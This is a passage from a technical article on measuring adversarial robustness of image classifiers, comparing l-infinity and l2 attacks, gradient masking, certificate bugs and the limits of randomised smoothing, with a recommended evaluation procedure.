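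aRUB can underestimate or overestimate the adversarial loss. The scores of a ReLU network are exactly linear only near the input, so the estimated leads can be too small at larger radii. Giving each wrong class its own worst perturbation inflates the estimated loss. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that this usually makes up for the underestimate, but they acknowledge that aRUB may not always be an upper bound.

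Every 500 training steps, they compared aRUB with the loss under PGD for networks trained on 46 mostly small public datasets. The table shows how often aRUB was higher in the l∞ tests.

| l∞ radius | aRUB above the PGD loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1.0 | 79% |

Only the failures are conclusive. In 21% of comparisons at radius 1.0, aRUB was no higher than the loss PGD found, so it was not a strict upper bound in those cases. At radius 0.01, it exceeded the PGD loss in 99% of comparisons, but a stronger attack might have found a loss above aRUB in some of them. The comparisons also used average losses, so aRUB could have been too low on individual examples even when it was higher on average.

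The SOAR objective appeared to fail the same test: its value was 1.57, compared with 7.0 for PGD. Comparing attacks in two norms could not have shown this, because it does not use the objective's value.

### Certificates need checking too

The inequalities assume that U∞ and U₂ are correct, but the software that computes them can contain errors. Version 0.7.0 of auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN is built on, sometimes returned incorrect bounds. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, discovered the problem when a sampled input violated a certificate for a sequence model, and traced it to two errors in the library's relaxations.

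One error was in the upper bound on x². The correct upper line joins the two ends of the curve, but by default the library could replace it with a tangent at the midpoint, which lies below the curve everywhere else. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the tangent at 1 gives an upper bound of 2.0, while the true maximum is 2.25. The bound was wrong on 36 of 60 random boxes.

The other error was that the library made the upper line too flat for exponentials, sigmoids and hyperbolic tangents on intervals narrower than 10⁻⁸. The resulting errors in the margin were only about 10⁻⁸, but at the smallest perturbations they were more than half the amount the margin could change.

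Xie and Alanwar also tested the library with perturbations of size zero, where a valid lower bound on the margin can't exceed the margin itself. In one of the library's modes, 23 bounds exceeded it, three of them by about 2.9 or more. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to rounding errors that grow as the calculation moves through a long sequence.

A plain ReLU classifier computes its scores without any of the functions that have faulty relaxations, although cross-entropy uses an exponential. Rounding is a wider concern. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that misled every verifier they tested by exploiting the order and precision of arithmetic on the machine that runs the network.

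A certificate below the true l∞ adversarial loss can make a tight l2 bound appear loose. Suppose a faulty tool returns U∞ = 15 for the SOAR network when the exact l∞ loss is 22. The calculation would give a gap of at least 5.15, even if the exact l2 loss were also 22 and the true gap were therefore zero.

Anyone who uses a certificate should therefore check that U∞ is at least A∞ on every image, and that U₂ is at least as large as both attacks' losses. Like the other comparisons with attacks, these checks can only expose errors. An l∞ attack that found a loss of 16 would disprove the faulty certificate, but the published attack's 7.0 would not. The verification competition includes a benchmark for this problem, with counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. Every question in the benchmark's 2025 edition had a counterexample, so a tool that reported a proof probably had a bug, as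 *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes.

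## How weak attacks distort the comparison

Few networks have a useful certificate, so the comparison usually depends on the two attacks alone. Ma and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on their CIFAR-10 networks in each ball. The SOAR network kept the right label for 55.00% of test images in the l∞ ball of radius 8/255 and 56.89% in the l2 ball of radius 1.74. Exact maxima could not give this result, because the l2 ball contains the l∞ ball and so the exact robust accuracy can't be higher there.

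The 1.9-point difference is small but probably not noise. The l∞ figures are averages over three training runs, and Ma and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.2 points for similar PGD attacks.

The contradiction also requires both figures to describe the same networks. Ma and colleagues don't say that they do, but they treat SOAR training for an l∞ radius of 8/255 as equivalent to training for an l2 radius of 1.74, so they had no reason to train a second set. Their results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, also suggest that they used the same networks for both norms. SOAR's accuracy on unperturbed images is 91.23% in both the l∞ and the l2 results, while TRADES, a competing method that they trained separately for each norm, has 84.48% in one and 91.94% in the other.

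### One network, five attacks

Ma and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks, and reported each one separately:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is the self-tuning version of PGD from section 3.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search, but tries to make one chosen wrong class overtake the right class, and then repeats this with other wrong classes. DLR stands for difference of logits ratio, where logits are the network's scores.
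- **Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface, moves onto it, and pulls the result back towards the original image. The attack succeeds if the perturbation fits inside the ball.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it helps the attack.

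An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if the network classifies it correctly under all four component attacks. The table shows the share of images that SOAR networks classified correctly under each attack, next to the PGD results.

| Attack | l∞ ball, 8/255 | l2 ball, 1.74 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 55.00% | 56.89% | −1.89 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 53.40% | 51.37% | 2.03 |
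| Square Attack | 35.94% | 21.34% | 14.60 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 18.25% | 0.97% | 17.28 |
| Targeted FAB | 20.22% | 1.05% | 19.17 |

Depending on the attack, switching to the l2 ball either makes these networks look slightly more robust or lowers their accuracy by up to 19 points. Comparing the mean losses from section 4 gives yet another result, since the l2 loss was 2.9 times the l∞ loss.

Targeted APGD-DLR left only 0.97% of images correct in the l2 ball, so PGD had missed errors on at least 55.9% of images, nearly all of those it left correct. In the l∞ ball, PGD missed errors on at least 36.8% of images. PGD missed more errors in the l2 ball, which explains the wrong sign.

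A strong l∞ attack also puts an upper limit on the true difference in accuracy, even without a certificate, because robust accuracy can't fall below zero. The exact l∞ robust accuracy is at most 18.25%, so switching to the l2 ball can lower accuracy by at most 18.25 points. With PGD alone, this limit would have been 55 points. The true difference could still be close to zero, since a better l∞ attack might also find errors on nearly every image.

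### Gradient masking

The clearest case of gradient masking comes from an earlier version of SOAR. The final version computes its penalty at a point found by a one-step attack. Ma and colleagues also trained networks with the penalty computed at the original image, which they call zero initialisation, or at a randomly perturbed image. They tested all three versions with 20-step l∞ PGD, first using the network's own gradients (a white-box attack) and then using perturbations transferred from a separate, undefended network.

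| Where SOAR computes the penalty | No attack | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| Random perturbation | 91.70% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| One-step attack | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

An attacker with access to the network's gradients should do at least as well as one without. With zero initialisation, the white-box attack left 89.24% of images correctly classified, while perturbations made for another network left only 2.86%. Adversarial examples existed for almost every image, but the network's gradients didn't lead PGD to them.

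The gap measured by the two-norm comparison on that network would probably have been small, because both attacks would have found little loss. The l2 surrogate bound would therefore have looked tight regardless of the true gap.

The final version passes the transfer test because the white-box attack is stronger than the transfer attack. Ma and colleagues took this as evidence against gradient masking and added two more checks. In the first, an average of 3,069 of the 3,072 entries in the network's gradient were non-zero, compared with 1,043 under zero initialisation. In the second, PGD with an l∞ radius of 1, which allows any image, reduced accuracy to 0%.

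Neither check is very strong. A gradient can be non-zero in every coordinate and still lead away from the nearest error. With a radius of 1, PGD's random start alone pushes about half of all pixel values to 0 or 1, so the network would probably fail even if its gradients were useless.

Ma and colleagues tested six training methods on the same architecture. For five of them, Square Attack was weaker than APGD with cross-entropy, leaving between 1 and 10 percentage points more accuracy. For the sixth, SOAR, it was much stronger, leaving 35.94% accuracy where APGD left 53.40%. Square Attack is a random search, so it should not beat an attack that uses the gradient unless the gradient is misleading.

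Some gradient-free attacks are too weak to expose the problem. The SOAR network still classified 68.57% of images correctly under SimBA, another attack that uses only the network's outputs. This was more than any competing network, so SOAR would have looked like the most robust method if SimBA had been the only attack used.

If accuracy levels off while the l2 ball keeps growing, it's worth suspecting the attack first. The PGD results on SOAR showed this pattern. As the radius grew from 1.0 to 1.74, accuracy under PGD fell from 47.53% to 28.09% on a network with ordinary adversarial training, but only from 60.90% to 56.89% on SOAR. Ma and colleagues read the flatter curve as robustness, but SOAR's accuracy under targeted APGD-DLR fell from 16.55% to 0.97% over the same range.

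Ma and colleagues point out that masking may not account for all of SOAR's apparent robustness. At an l∞ radius of 4/255, SOAR's networks still classified 52.64% of images correctly under targeted APGD-DLR. That is lower than the 60.11% for ordinary adversarial training, but far above zero.

### Why the attack's loss matters

Changing the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR and targeting particular classes lowered SOAR's accuracy in the l∞ ball by 35 points, and the other five methods' accuracy by 1 to 6 points.

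Rounding may be part of the problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 when its score leads the others by more than about 17. The loss and the correct class's part of the gradient are then exactly 0. Both PGD steps rescale the gradient to a fixed size, which helps when the gradient is small but can't restore a part that has become zero.

SOAR networks are unusually confident. Their average top probability was 97.7% on test images and 97.9% after a one-step attack. With ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 70.3% and 65.5%. With zero initialisation, the average was 99.99%, even though 8% of the answers were wrong.

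Cross-entropy can also lead the attack towards the wrong class. Write z_k for the score of class k, p_k for its probability and y for the right class. The gradient is then

∇L = Σ p_k ∇(z_k − z_y), summed over the wrong classes k.

The attack's gradient weights each wrong class by its current probability. If one wrong class has a score 5 points above another's, it gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight, and the attack pushes almost entirely toward that class. The attack then fails if that class can't overtake the right one, even when the other class could. Doubling all the scores makes the imbalance worse without changing any predicted label, so networks with large scores are more prone to this problem.

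The DLR loss removes the dependence on scale. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = (best wrong score − right score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is positive when the network misclassifies the input, and multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves it unchanged. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the score of a chosen class and slightly changes the denominator. Trying several target classes in turn can find errors that the attack misses when it pursues only the most probable wrong class.

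We can't tell from these results which problem affected SOAR more. The cross-entropy attack was untargeted and the DLR attack was targeted, so both the loss and the targeting changed. A targeted cross-entropy attack would have separated their effects.

A tightness test can use one loss to guide the attack and measure another. Any perturbation found with DLR is permitted, so its cross-entropy is a valid lower bound on the adversarial loss. Nobody seems to have reported the cross-entropy that the DLR attacks reached on SOAR, so we don't know how those attacks would change the measured gap of 13.2.

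### Extra loss on images that are already wrong

PGD reached a mean loss of 7.0 in the l∞ ball and 20.15 in the l2 ball. With the same settings, accuracy was 56.06% in the l∞ ball and 56.89% in the l2 ball. The l2 attack's mean loss was almost three times as high, but the network misclassified slightly fewer images under it.

Most of the extra loss must therefore have come from images that were already misclassified. A correctly classified image has a cross-entropy of at most 2.3. If the loss and accuracy figures describe similar networks and images, correctly classified images contribute at most 1.3 to either mean. The misclassified images would then have an average loss of 13 to 16 under the l∞ attack and 44 to 47 under the l2 attack, and would account for at least 90% of the measured gap.

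The gap could come from even fewer images. The network misclassified about 12% of test images before any attack. An extra loss of 109 on each of those images would produce the whole gap, even if the bound were tight on every image the network originally got right. A loss of that size is plausible, because the l2 attack reached a mean loss of 112 on the network before SOAR training.

That earlier network is an even clearer example. PGD in the l∞ ball left only 0.14% of its images correctly classified, so a larger ball could lower accuracy by at most another 0.14 points. The l2 surrogate bound was therefore almost exactly tight for the network's error rate but very loose for its mean cross-entropy, where the measured gap was 36.1.

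Losses and accuracies also need to be measured at the same radius. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compares two small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with l∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.2. Their mean losses under PGD were 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. The paper concludes that mean loss doesn't reliably distinguish levels of robustness.

But it measured the losses at radius 0.1 and those accuracies at radius 0.2. At radius 0.1, the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, about as close to each other as the losses were. The result does show that mean loss at one radius may be a poor predictor of errors at a larger one. It is also easy to mix results from different radii when comparing two norms, because the radii are already different numbers.

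### An attack that fails in only one norm

Gradient masking can affect one of the two attacks much more than the other. The best-known case is the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues trained against l∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. In 2018 they reported that l2 PGD greatly overstated the network's l2 robustness. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted label, found adversarial examples at much shorter l2 distances. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the image misclassified. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh described the same masking in 2019 and found that it also interfered with training MNIST networks to resist several norms at once.

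Madry and colleagues traced the problem to the network's first layer, which had learned to threshold the pixels. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(pixel − 0.3) outputs 0 for a black pixel, whose value is 0. Raising the pixel by up to 0.3, the most the l∞ constraint permits, leaves that output unchanged. An l2 attacker can change it by raising the pixel as far as 1, but the unit's slope at 0 is zero, so it contributes no gradient that would lead PGD to raise the pixel.

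On such a network, the l∞ attack may come close to its maximum while the l2 attack misses most of the loss outside the l∞ cube, so the measured gap is too small. On MNIST, the matched l2 ball is large enough for dozens of full-range pixel changes, so the bound could look tight on these networks even though it is likely to be loose.

### Too few steps, or steps that are too short

Some networks need far more PGD steps than others, even for the same norm and radius. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a new final layer for 100 classes. They counted how many of the images each network initially classified correctly were still classified correctly after PGD with five restarts for each of two step sizes.

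In the l∞ ball, increasing the attack from 10 to 100 steps lowered survival by 27.7 points for ViT-B/16 but by only 1.7 points for DINO ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture and different training. In the l2 ball, ViT-B/16's survival fell from 60.1% after 10 steps to 8.4% after 200.

A difference of 27.7 points is larger than any difference between norms in the SOAR table. If someone attacked ViT-B/16 with few steps in one ball and many in the other, the number of steps could affect the result more than the norm does.

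A useful predictor of which networks would collapse was how much further the 10-step attack lowered the right class's lead than a single step did, relative to the drop that a linear approximation predicts. Across the 42 networks, the median of this quantity had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later drop in survival rate, compared with −0.006 for the survival rate after 10 steps. Computing it takes almost no extra work, so it's an easy way to find out whether a network needs a longer attack.

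Nearly all of the 42 networks had ordinary training. Huang and colleagues also tested four adversarially trained networks, and survival did not fall for any of them when the l2 attack went from 10 steps to 200. But that test used an l2 radius of only 0.25, and the matched radius for a common ImageNet l∞ limit of 4/255 is 6.1. Attacks on adversarially trained networks may well need more steps at that larger radius.

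Short steps can make PGD weaker than a single full-sized step. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network that detects malicious network traffic. Each attack could change every input feature by up to ε, and they averaged accuracy over values of ε from 0 to 0.30. Every PGD run had 10 steps, so the step size limited how far a feature could move.

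| Attack | Farthest a feature can move when ε = 0.30 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One full-sized step | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

PGD beat the single-step attack only when its steps were long enough to reach the limit, which is consistent with the reach condition in section 3. Rajhans and Khawarev blame clipping at small values of ε for PGD's weaker results, but their arithmetic is wrong. Ten steps of 0.01 cover 0.10, which is more than enough for their smallest limit of 0.033 but only a third of their largest, so PGD fell short at the larger limits.

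When comparing the two norms, people may mistakenly reuse an l∞ step size in the l2 ball. Twenty l2 steps of length 2/255 cover 0.16, only 9% of the matched radius for CIFAR-10. The measured gap would then be far too small, or negative.

An attack's results can stop changing before it finds the maximum loss, though running it until they do is still a sensible precaution. Increasing l∞ PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy on SOAR only from 56.06% to 54.69%, and 50 restarts of 20 steps lowered it to 54.20%. Each of these results would have looked converged, but they were all about 36 percentage points above the accuracy under targeted APGD-DLR.

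Rajhans and Khawarev found a more extreme case with XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. Its output is constant over small regions, so it has no useful gradient. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by making small changes to the input, lowered the phishing-link detector's average accuracy only from 0.981 to 0.980. Increasing the steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. Square Attack reduced the average to 0.362. ZOO doesn't need the model's gradients, but it still relies on the output changing smoothly, so it is a poor substitute for a truly gradient-free attack.

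### Radii that only look comparable

Radii that look equal in different norms can describe attacks of very different sizes. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025, revised 2026) tests a system that spots defects in photographs of manufactured products. It uses 20 steps of PGD, first with an l∞ radius of 8/255 and then with an l2 radius of 64/255. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen defective item a higher anomaly score than a normal one.

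| Dataset | No attack | l∞ PGD, 8/255 | l2 PGD, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 59.4% | 73.3% |

The l2 radius is numerically eight times the l∞ radius, but the l2 attack did far less damage. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that l2 attacks are weaker at comparable budgets because the l2 limit spreads the perturbation across all pixels. However, the l2 limit doesn't require the perturbation to be spread out, since an attacker can put all of it into a few pixels.

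The small l2 radius is a simpler explanation. The images have 448 by 448 pixels and three colour channels, or 602,112 coordinates, so the matched l2 radius is about 24.3. The radius used, 64/255 (about 0.25), is about 97 times smaller. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, would change each colour value by less than a tenth of one level on the 0–255 scale. These results are therefore not evidence about which norm is more dangerous or how tight the l2 surrogate bound is.

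### A procedure for the comparison

No set of attacks can guarantee the right answer, but the following procedure would avoid the failures above.

1. **Match the radii.** Use ε for the l∞ ball and √d·ε for the l2 ball, with the same network, images and pixel range. Record the loss and accuracy without an attack.

2. **Give both attacks equal effort.** Allow each the same number of gradient computations, and tune the step size separately in each ball or let APGD set it. Equal effort doesn't guarantee equal strength, so treat this as a starting point.

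3. **Plot the results against the number of steps.** Keep doubling the steps in both balls until neither the loss nor the accuracy changes much. For all 42 of Huang and colleagues' networks together, 10-step attacks took about 2 GPU-hours and 200-step attacks took 41, so this is affordable for most research groups. Also plot accuracy against the radius, which should fall towards zero as the ball grows.

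4. **Use several random starts.** Keep the highest loss found for each image, and check how much the last few starts added.

5. **Attack with several losses.** Include cross-entropy and a targeted loss based on score differences, such as DLR. Then compute the cross-entropy of every perturbation found. AutoAttack normally stops working on an image once the label changes, which is fine for measuring accuracy but can leave the loss far too low. Each attack should instead run to the end on every image.

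6. **Exchange results between the balls.** First record how the l2 attack does from random starts, and count the images on which it finds less loss than the l∞ attack. Then start the l2 attack from the l∞ result, and the l∞ attack from the clipped l2 result.

7. **Run a gradient-free attack in both balls.** Square Attack is a reasonable choice. If it often finds errors or higher losses that the gradient attacks missed, the gradients are unreliable and the measured gap isn't worth much until a better attack is available.

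8. **Compute the gap for each image.** Report the median and the spread as well as the mean, and give separate figures for images that the network still classifies correctly under the l∞ attack. On those images, extra loss in the l2 ball can mean a new error.

9. **Report both loss and error.** Give the mean loss and the robust accuracy for each ball, at the same radii and under the same attacks. If the loss gap is large and the accuracies are nearly equal, the l2 ball is mostly adding loss to images that the network already gets wrong.

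## The cost of the same norm conversion in certified robustness

Certified robustness gives another way to study the effect of replacing an l∞ ball with an l2 ball, without running any attack. Randomised smoothing, a widely used certification method, produces guarantees for l2 balls. To get a guarantee for the l∞ ball of radius ε, researchers use the l2 guarantee at the matched radius, √d·ε. The accuracies they report give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by replacing the ball.

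### How noise produces an l2 guarantee

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so each class's share of the answers can change only slightly, whatever base classifier is used.

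Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in 2019, and Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, restate it. Suppose the base classifier gives class A to a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then keeps answering A for every perturbation whose l2 length is below

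(σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a Gaussian. Most implementations set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula describes the worst base classifier that fits the observed p_A. That classifier answers A on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other, and the boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. A perturbation of that length, perpendicular to the boundary, moves the image onto it, so half of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side. No other base classifier with the same p_A can lose its majority under a smaller perturbation.

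With σ = 0.12 and p_A = 0.99, the certified l2 radius is 0.28. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so the converted l∞ radius is 0.005, or about 1.3/255.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, typically 100,000. Even if the network gives the same answer for all of them, this only shows with 99.9% confidence that p_A is above 0.99993. The certified radius therefore can't exceed about 3.8σ, and a larger radius requires more noise.

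### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compares converted results with those of methods that certify l∞ robustness directly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a network is guaranteed to classify every point in the ball correctly. The table also gives the least noise that could certify each radius, calculated from the 3.8σ limit.

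| ε | Matched l2 radius | Least noise, σ | Smoothing, converted | Best direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.435 | 0.11 | 62.6% | 60.5% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 24.0–25.2% | 40.06% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.91 | 10% | 29.04% |

None of the figures in the table is later than 2021. At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues found no published l∞ results for smoothing, so they used two l2 results at radius 1.75. That radius is slightly larger than the matched one, so the converted accuracy may be slightly higher than the table shows. The 10% at 16/255 is chance level. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is right 10% of the time under any perturbation.

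The best direct result at 2/255 came from COLT, which combines adversarial training with a convex relaxation. At the two larger radii, it came from Zhang and colleagues' own l∞-distance network. Each unit in that network computes ‖z − w‖∞ + b, the largest absolute difference between a coordinate of its input z and the matching weight, plus an offset b. If no coordinate of z changes by more than ε, the unit's output can't change by more than ε, and the same holds for the whole network. The label therefore can't change if the top score leads the next one by more than 2ε, and a single run of the network is enough to check this.

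The amount of noise explains most of the pattern. At 2/255, smoothing needs noise of about 29 levels on the 0–255 scale, which leaves most images recognisable. Blum and colleagues obtained the 62.6% with σ = 0.12, just above the minimum, and their smoothed classifier got 78.8% of unperturbed images right. They had also trained it against l2 perturbations of length 0.435, so the matched l2 ball worked well for both training and certification at this radius.

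At 8/255, the noise must be at least 116 levels. The smoothed classifier with the 25.2% result used σ = 0.5, or 128 levels, and classified only 52.3% of images correctly before any attack. At 16/255, the minimum is 233 levels, nearly the whole range from black to white, which leaves little of the image visible. Using more noise than the minimum lowers the share of copies that have to agree but makes each copy harder to classify.

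A classifier could in principle avoid this collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite a measurement that any two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by more than 54 levels in at least one pixel value. The l∞ balls of radius 16/255 around them therefore don't overlap, so some classifier could get every image right throughout its ball.

### How much of the shortfall is looseness

The 15-point shortfall at 8/255 may not be due only to replacing the cube with the l2 ball, because the two figures come from different networks. The smoothed classifiers are convolutional networks trained on noisy images, while the l∞-distance network is fully connected, with unusual units. Changing only the loss function and training schedule raised the l∞-distance network's certified accuracy from 33.30% to 40.06%, a gain of almost half the shortfall. COLT, which also certifies l∞ directly, reached only 27.5%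 at this radius, barely more than smoothing.

The difference in architecture can also favor the smoothed classifier. In the comparison at 2/255, the l∞-distance network classified 60.61% of unperturbed images correctly, a smaller share than the smoothed classifier could certify.

Working in the l∞ norm from the start doesn't guarantee a good result either. One direct approach is to restrict the weights of ordinary layers so that no output can change by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove that such networks fail on some very simple data, such as the logical AND of d binary inputs. A radius of 1/2 is possible for AND, but these networks can't certify more than 1/(2d). That limit shrinks faster with dimension than the 1/√d factor from the norm conversion.

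Even for one smoothed classifier, the converted certificate can fall short for two reasons. The certified l2 radius may be smaller than the true one, because the formula is derived for the worst base classifier. The conversion itself causes only the second shortfall, which can arise when the l2 ball contains errors that the cube doesn't.

The published figures put an upper limit on how much the norm conversion lowers robust accuracy. The smoothed classifier with 52.3% accuracy on unperturbed images can't have a higher exact l∞ robust accuracy than that at 8/255. Its certified accuracy in the l2 ball of radius 1.75 is 25.2%, which is a lower limit on its exact robust accuracy in that ball. Switching from the l∞ ball to the l2 ball therefore lowers its robust accuracy by at most about 27 points. The same subtraction gives a limit of 16 points for the classifier at 2/255. A good l∞ attack on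 either classifier would lower its limit.

For SOAR, only attacks suggest that the same conversion lowers accuracy by at most 18.25 points, and its true accuracy in the matched l2 ball could be zero. The smoothed classifier is provably correct on about a quarter of images in a slightly larger ball. However, this guarantee covers only classification error, so we can't infer anything from it about the mean cross-entropy, where SOAR's gap of 13.2 was measured.

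### Why other kinds of noise don't help much

Gaussian noise suits the l2 norm because its distribution is the same in every direction. In 2020, three groups proved limits on how much any other noise could improve on it for l∞.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent in each pixel value, with the same symmetric distribution and standard deviation σ everywhere. They assume that the certificate uses only the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the two most likely classes, and that it has to hold for every base classifier with those probabilities. The l∞ radius is then at most

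[σ/(2√2·√d)]·[1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂].

Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixel values. An attacker who adds ε to every value raises the sum by dε. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only √d·σ, because independent errors partly cancel. The attacker's shift therefore overwhelms the noise once ε is a few times σ/√d.

For two classes and p₁ = 0.9, this limit is about 1.75 times the converted Gaussian radius at the same σ. Better noise could therefore increase the radius a little, but by far less than a factor of √d. A different distribution might also raise p₁ by making the base classifier more accurate on noisy images, but Kumar and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the shape of the noise had almost no effect on p₁ at a fixed σ.

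Uniform noise over a cube, the shape of the l∞ ball, is a particularly bad choice. The certified l∞ radius is then below 2√3·σ/d, whatever the class probabilities. With σ = 0.12 on CIFAR-10, the radius is less than 0.04/255.

Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independence and allow any noise distribution, as long as the same one applies to every image. They require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whenever the top class's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than δ. The noise must then look nearly the same after a shift by any permitted perturbation, since otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change its answer. The cube of permitted perturbations has at least d/2 corners in mutually perpendicular directions, each at a distance of order √d·ε from the center, and the noise must be spread out along all of these directions. Its standard deviation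 must therefore grow in proportion to √d·ε in 99% of the pixel values.

They conclude that certifying an l2 radius and dividing by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do for l∞. This is right about the growth with d, but on small images the proven minimum is far below the noise that Gaussian smoothing needs. For ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the theorem requires a typical standard deviation of at least 0.087, while Gaussian noise needs about 2.6. For independent noise, the limit of Kumar and colleagues raises the minimum to about 1.2, which still doesn't rule out noise with about half the Gaussian's standard deviation.

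*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result, which holds even when the noise depends on the image. Very wide noise would make any classifier robust by making it ignore its input, so Yang and colleagues require that, for any two inputs far enough apart, some base classifier can still distinguish them after smoothing. Under this mild condition, any scheme that certifies from the probability of the right class alone is limited to an l∞ radius of order 1/√d. The constant is unspecified, so the result doesn't determine whether a radius of 8/255 is achievable on CIFAR-10.

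Higher resolution can offset this problem if the task stays the same. Neighbouring pixels often carry the same information, so a network can average the noise away and tolerate a larger σ. Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 at several resolutions and found that, with σ = 0.12, the base classifier became so much more accurate at higher resolution that the certified l∞ radius grew. But people usually use large images for harder tasks. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at a fixed σ, the certified l2 radius hardly rose, so the l∞ radius shrank by nearly a factor of 7, the ratio of the two values of √d.

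### Why the barriers don't apply to every l2 bound

All three results depend on how little information about the network a smoothing certificate uses. If it uses only the class probabilities, it must hold for every base classifier that could have produced them, including the one that adds up the pixel values. That classifier has a norm ratio of 1, so dividing its l2 radius by √d gives its exact l∞ radius.

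The conversion understates the l∞ radius of a network that relies on a single pixel value. Such a network has the same true radius in both norms, but on CIFAR-10 the conversion divides the l2 radius by 55. A certificate based only on class probabilities can't distinguish this network from one for which the conversion is tight.

The l2 surrogate bound is the maximum loss of one particular network, so the barriers don't determine how tight it is. Its tightness depends on how the network's sensitivity is spread over the pixels, and the same noisy copies contain some information about that spread.

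### Using the gradient as well

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) certify robustness using the probability of the top class and its gradient g with respect to the image. Smoothing makes this probability differentiable even when the base classifier returns only labels. Each component of g is an average over noisy copies of the image. A copy that the base classifier assigns to the top class contributes the noise in that pixel value divided by σ², and any other copy contributes zero.

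The resulting certified region is no longer a ball. How far it extends in a given direction depends on the angle to g, and it reaches least far directly opposite g, where the probability falls fastest. The region is also convex, so it contains the whole cube if it contains every corner. All corners are √d·ε from the centre, so the only one that needs checking is the corner most nearly opposite g, which is −ε·sign(g). The cosine of the angle between that corner and g is

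−‖g‖₁ / (√d·‖g‖₂),

or minus the reciprocal of the norm ratio.

If all the slopes are equal, the cosine is −1 and the corner lies in the worst direction. With Gaussian slopes, the cosine is about −0.8, an angle of 143 degrees, and the region may extend further in the corner's direction. The ordinary conversion leaves out any extra distance because it uses the worst direction's radius for every corner.

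The gain is easiest to calculate when the gradient g has the largest l2 norm that the class probability allows. The base classifier must then have a flat boundary, and the certified region is everything on the input's side of it. If the l2 radius is R, the l∞ radius is R·‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁ instead of R/√d, which is larger by a factor of the norm ratio, √d·‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁. For g = (3, 1, 1, 1) and R = 0.2, the ordinary conversion certifies an l∞ radius of 0.100, and using the gradient raises it to 0.115. A shorter gradient gives less information about direction, but it rules out the flat boundary that ordinary smoothing has to assume, which can increase the l2 radius itself.

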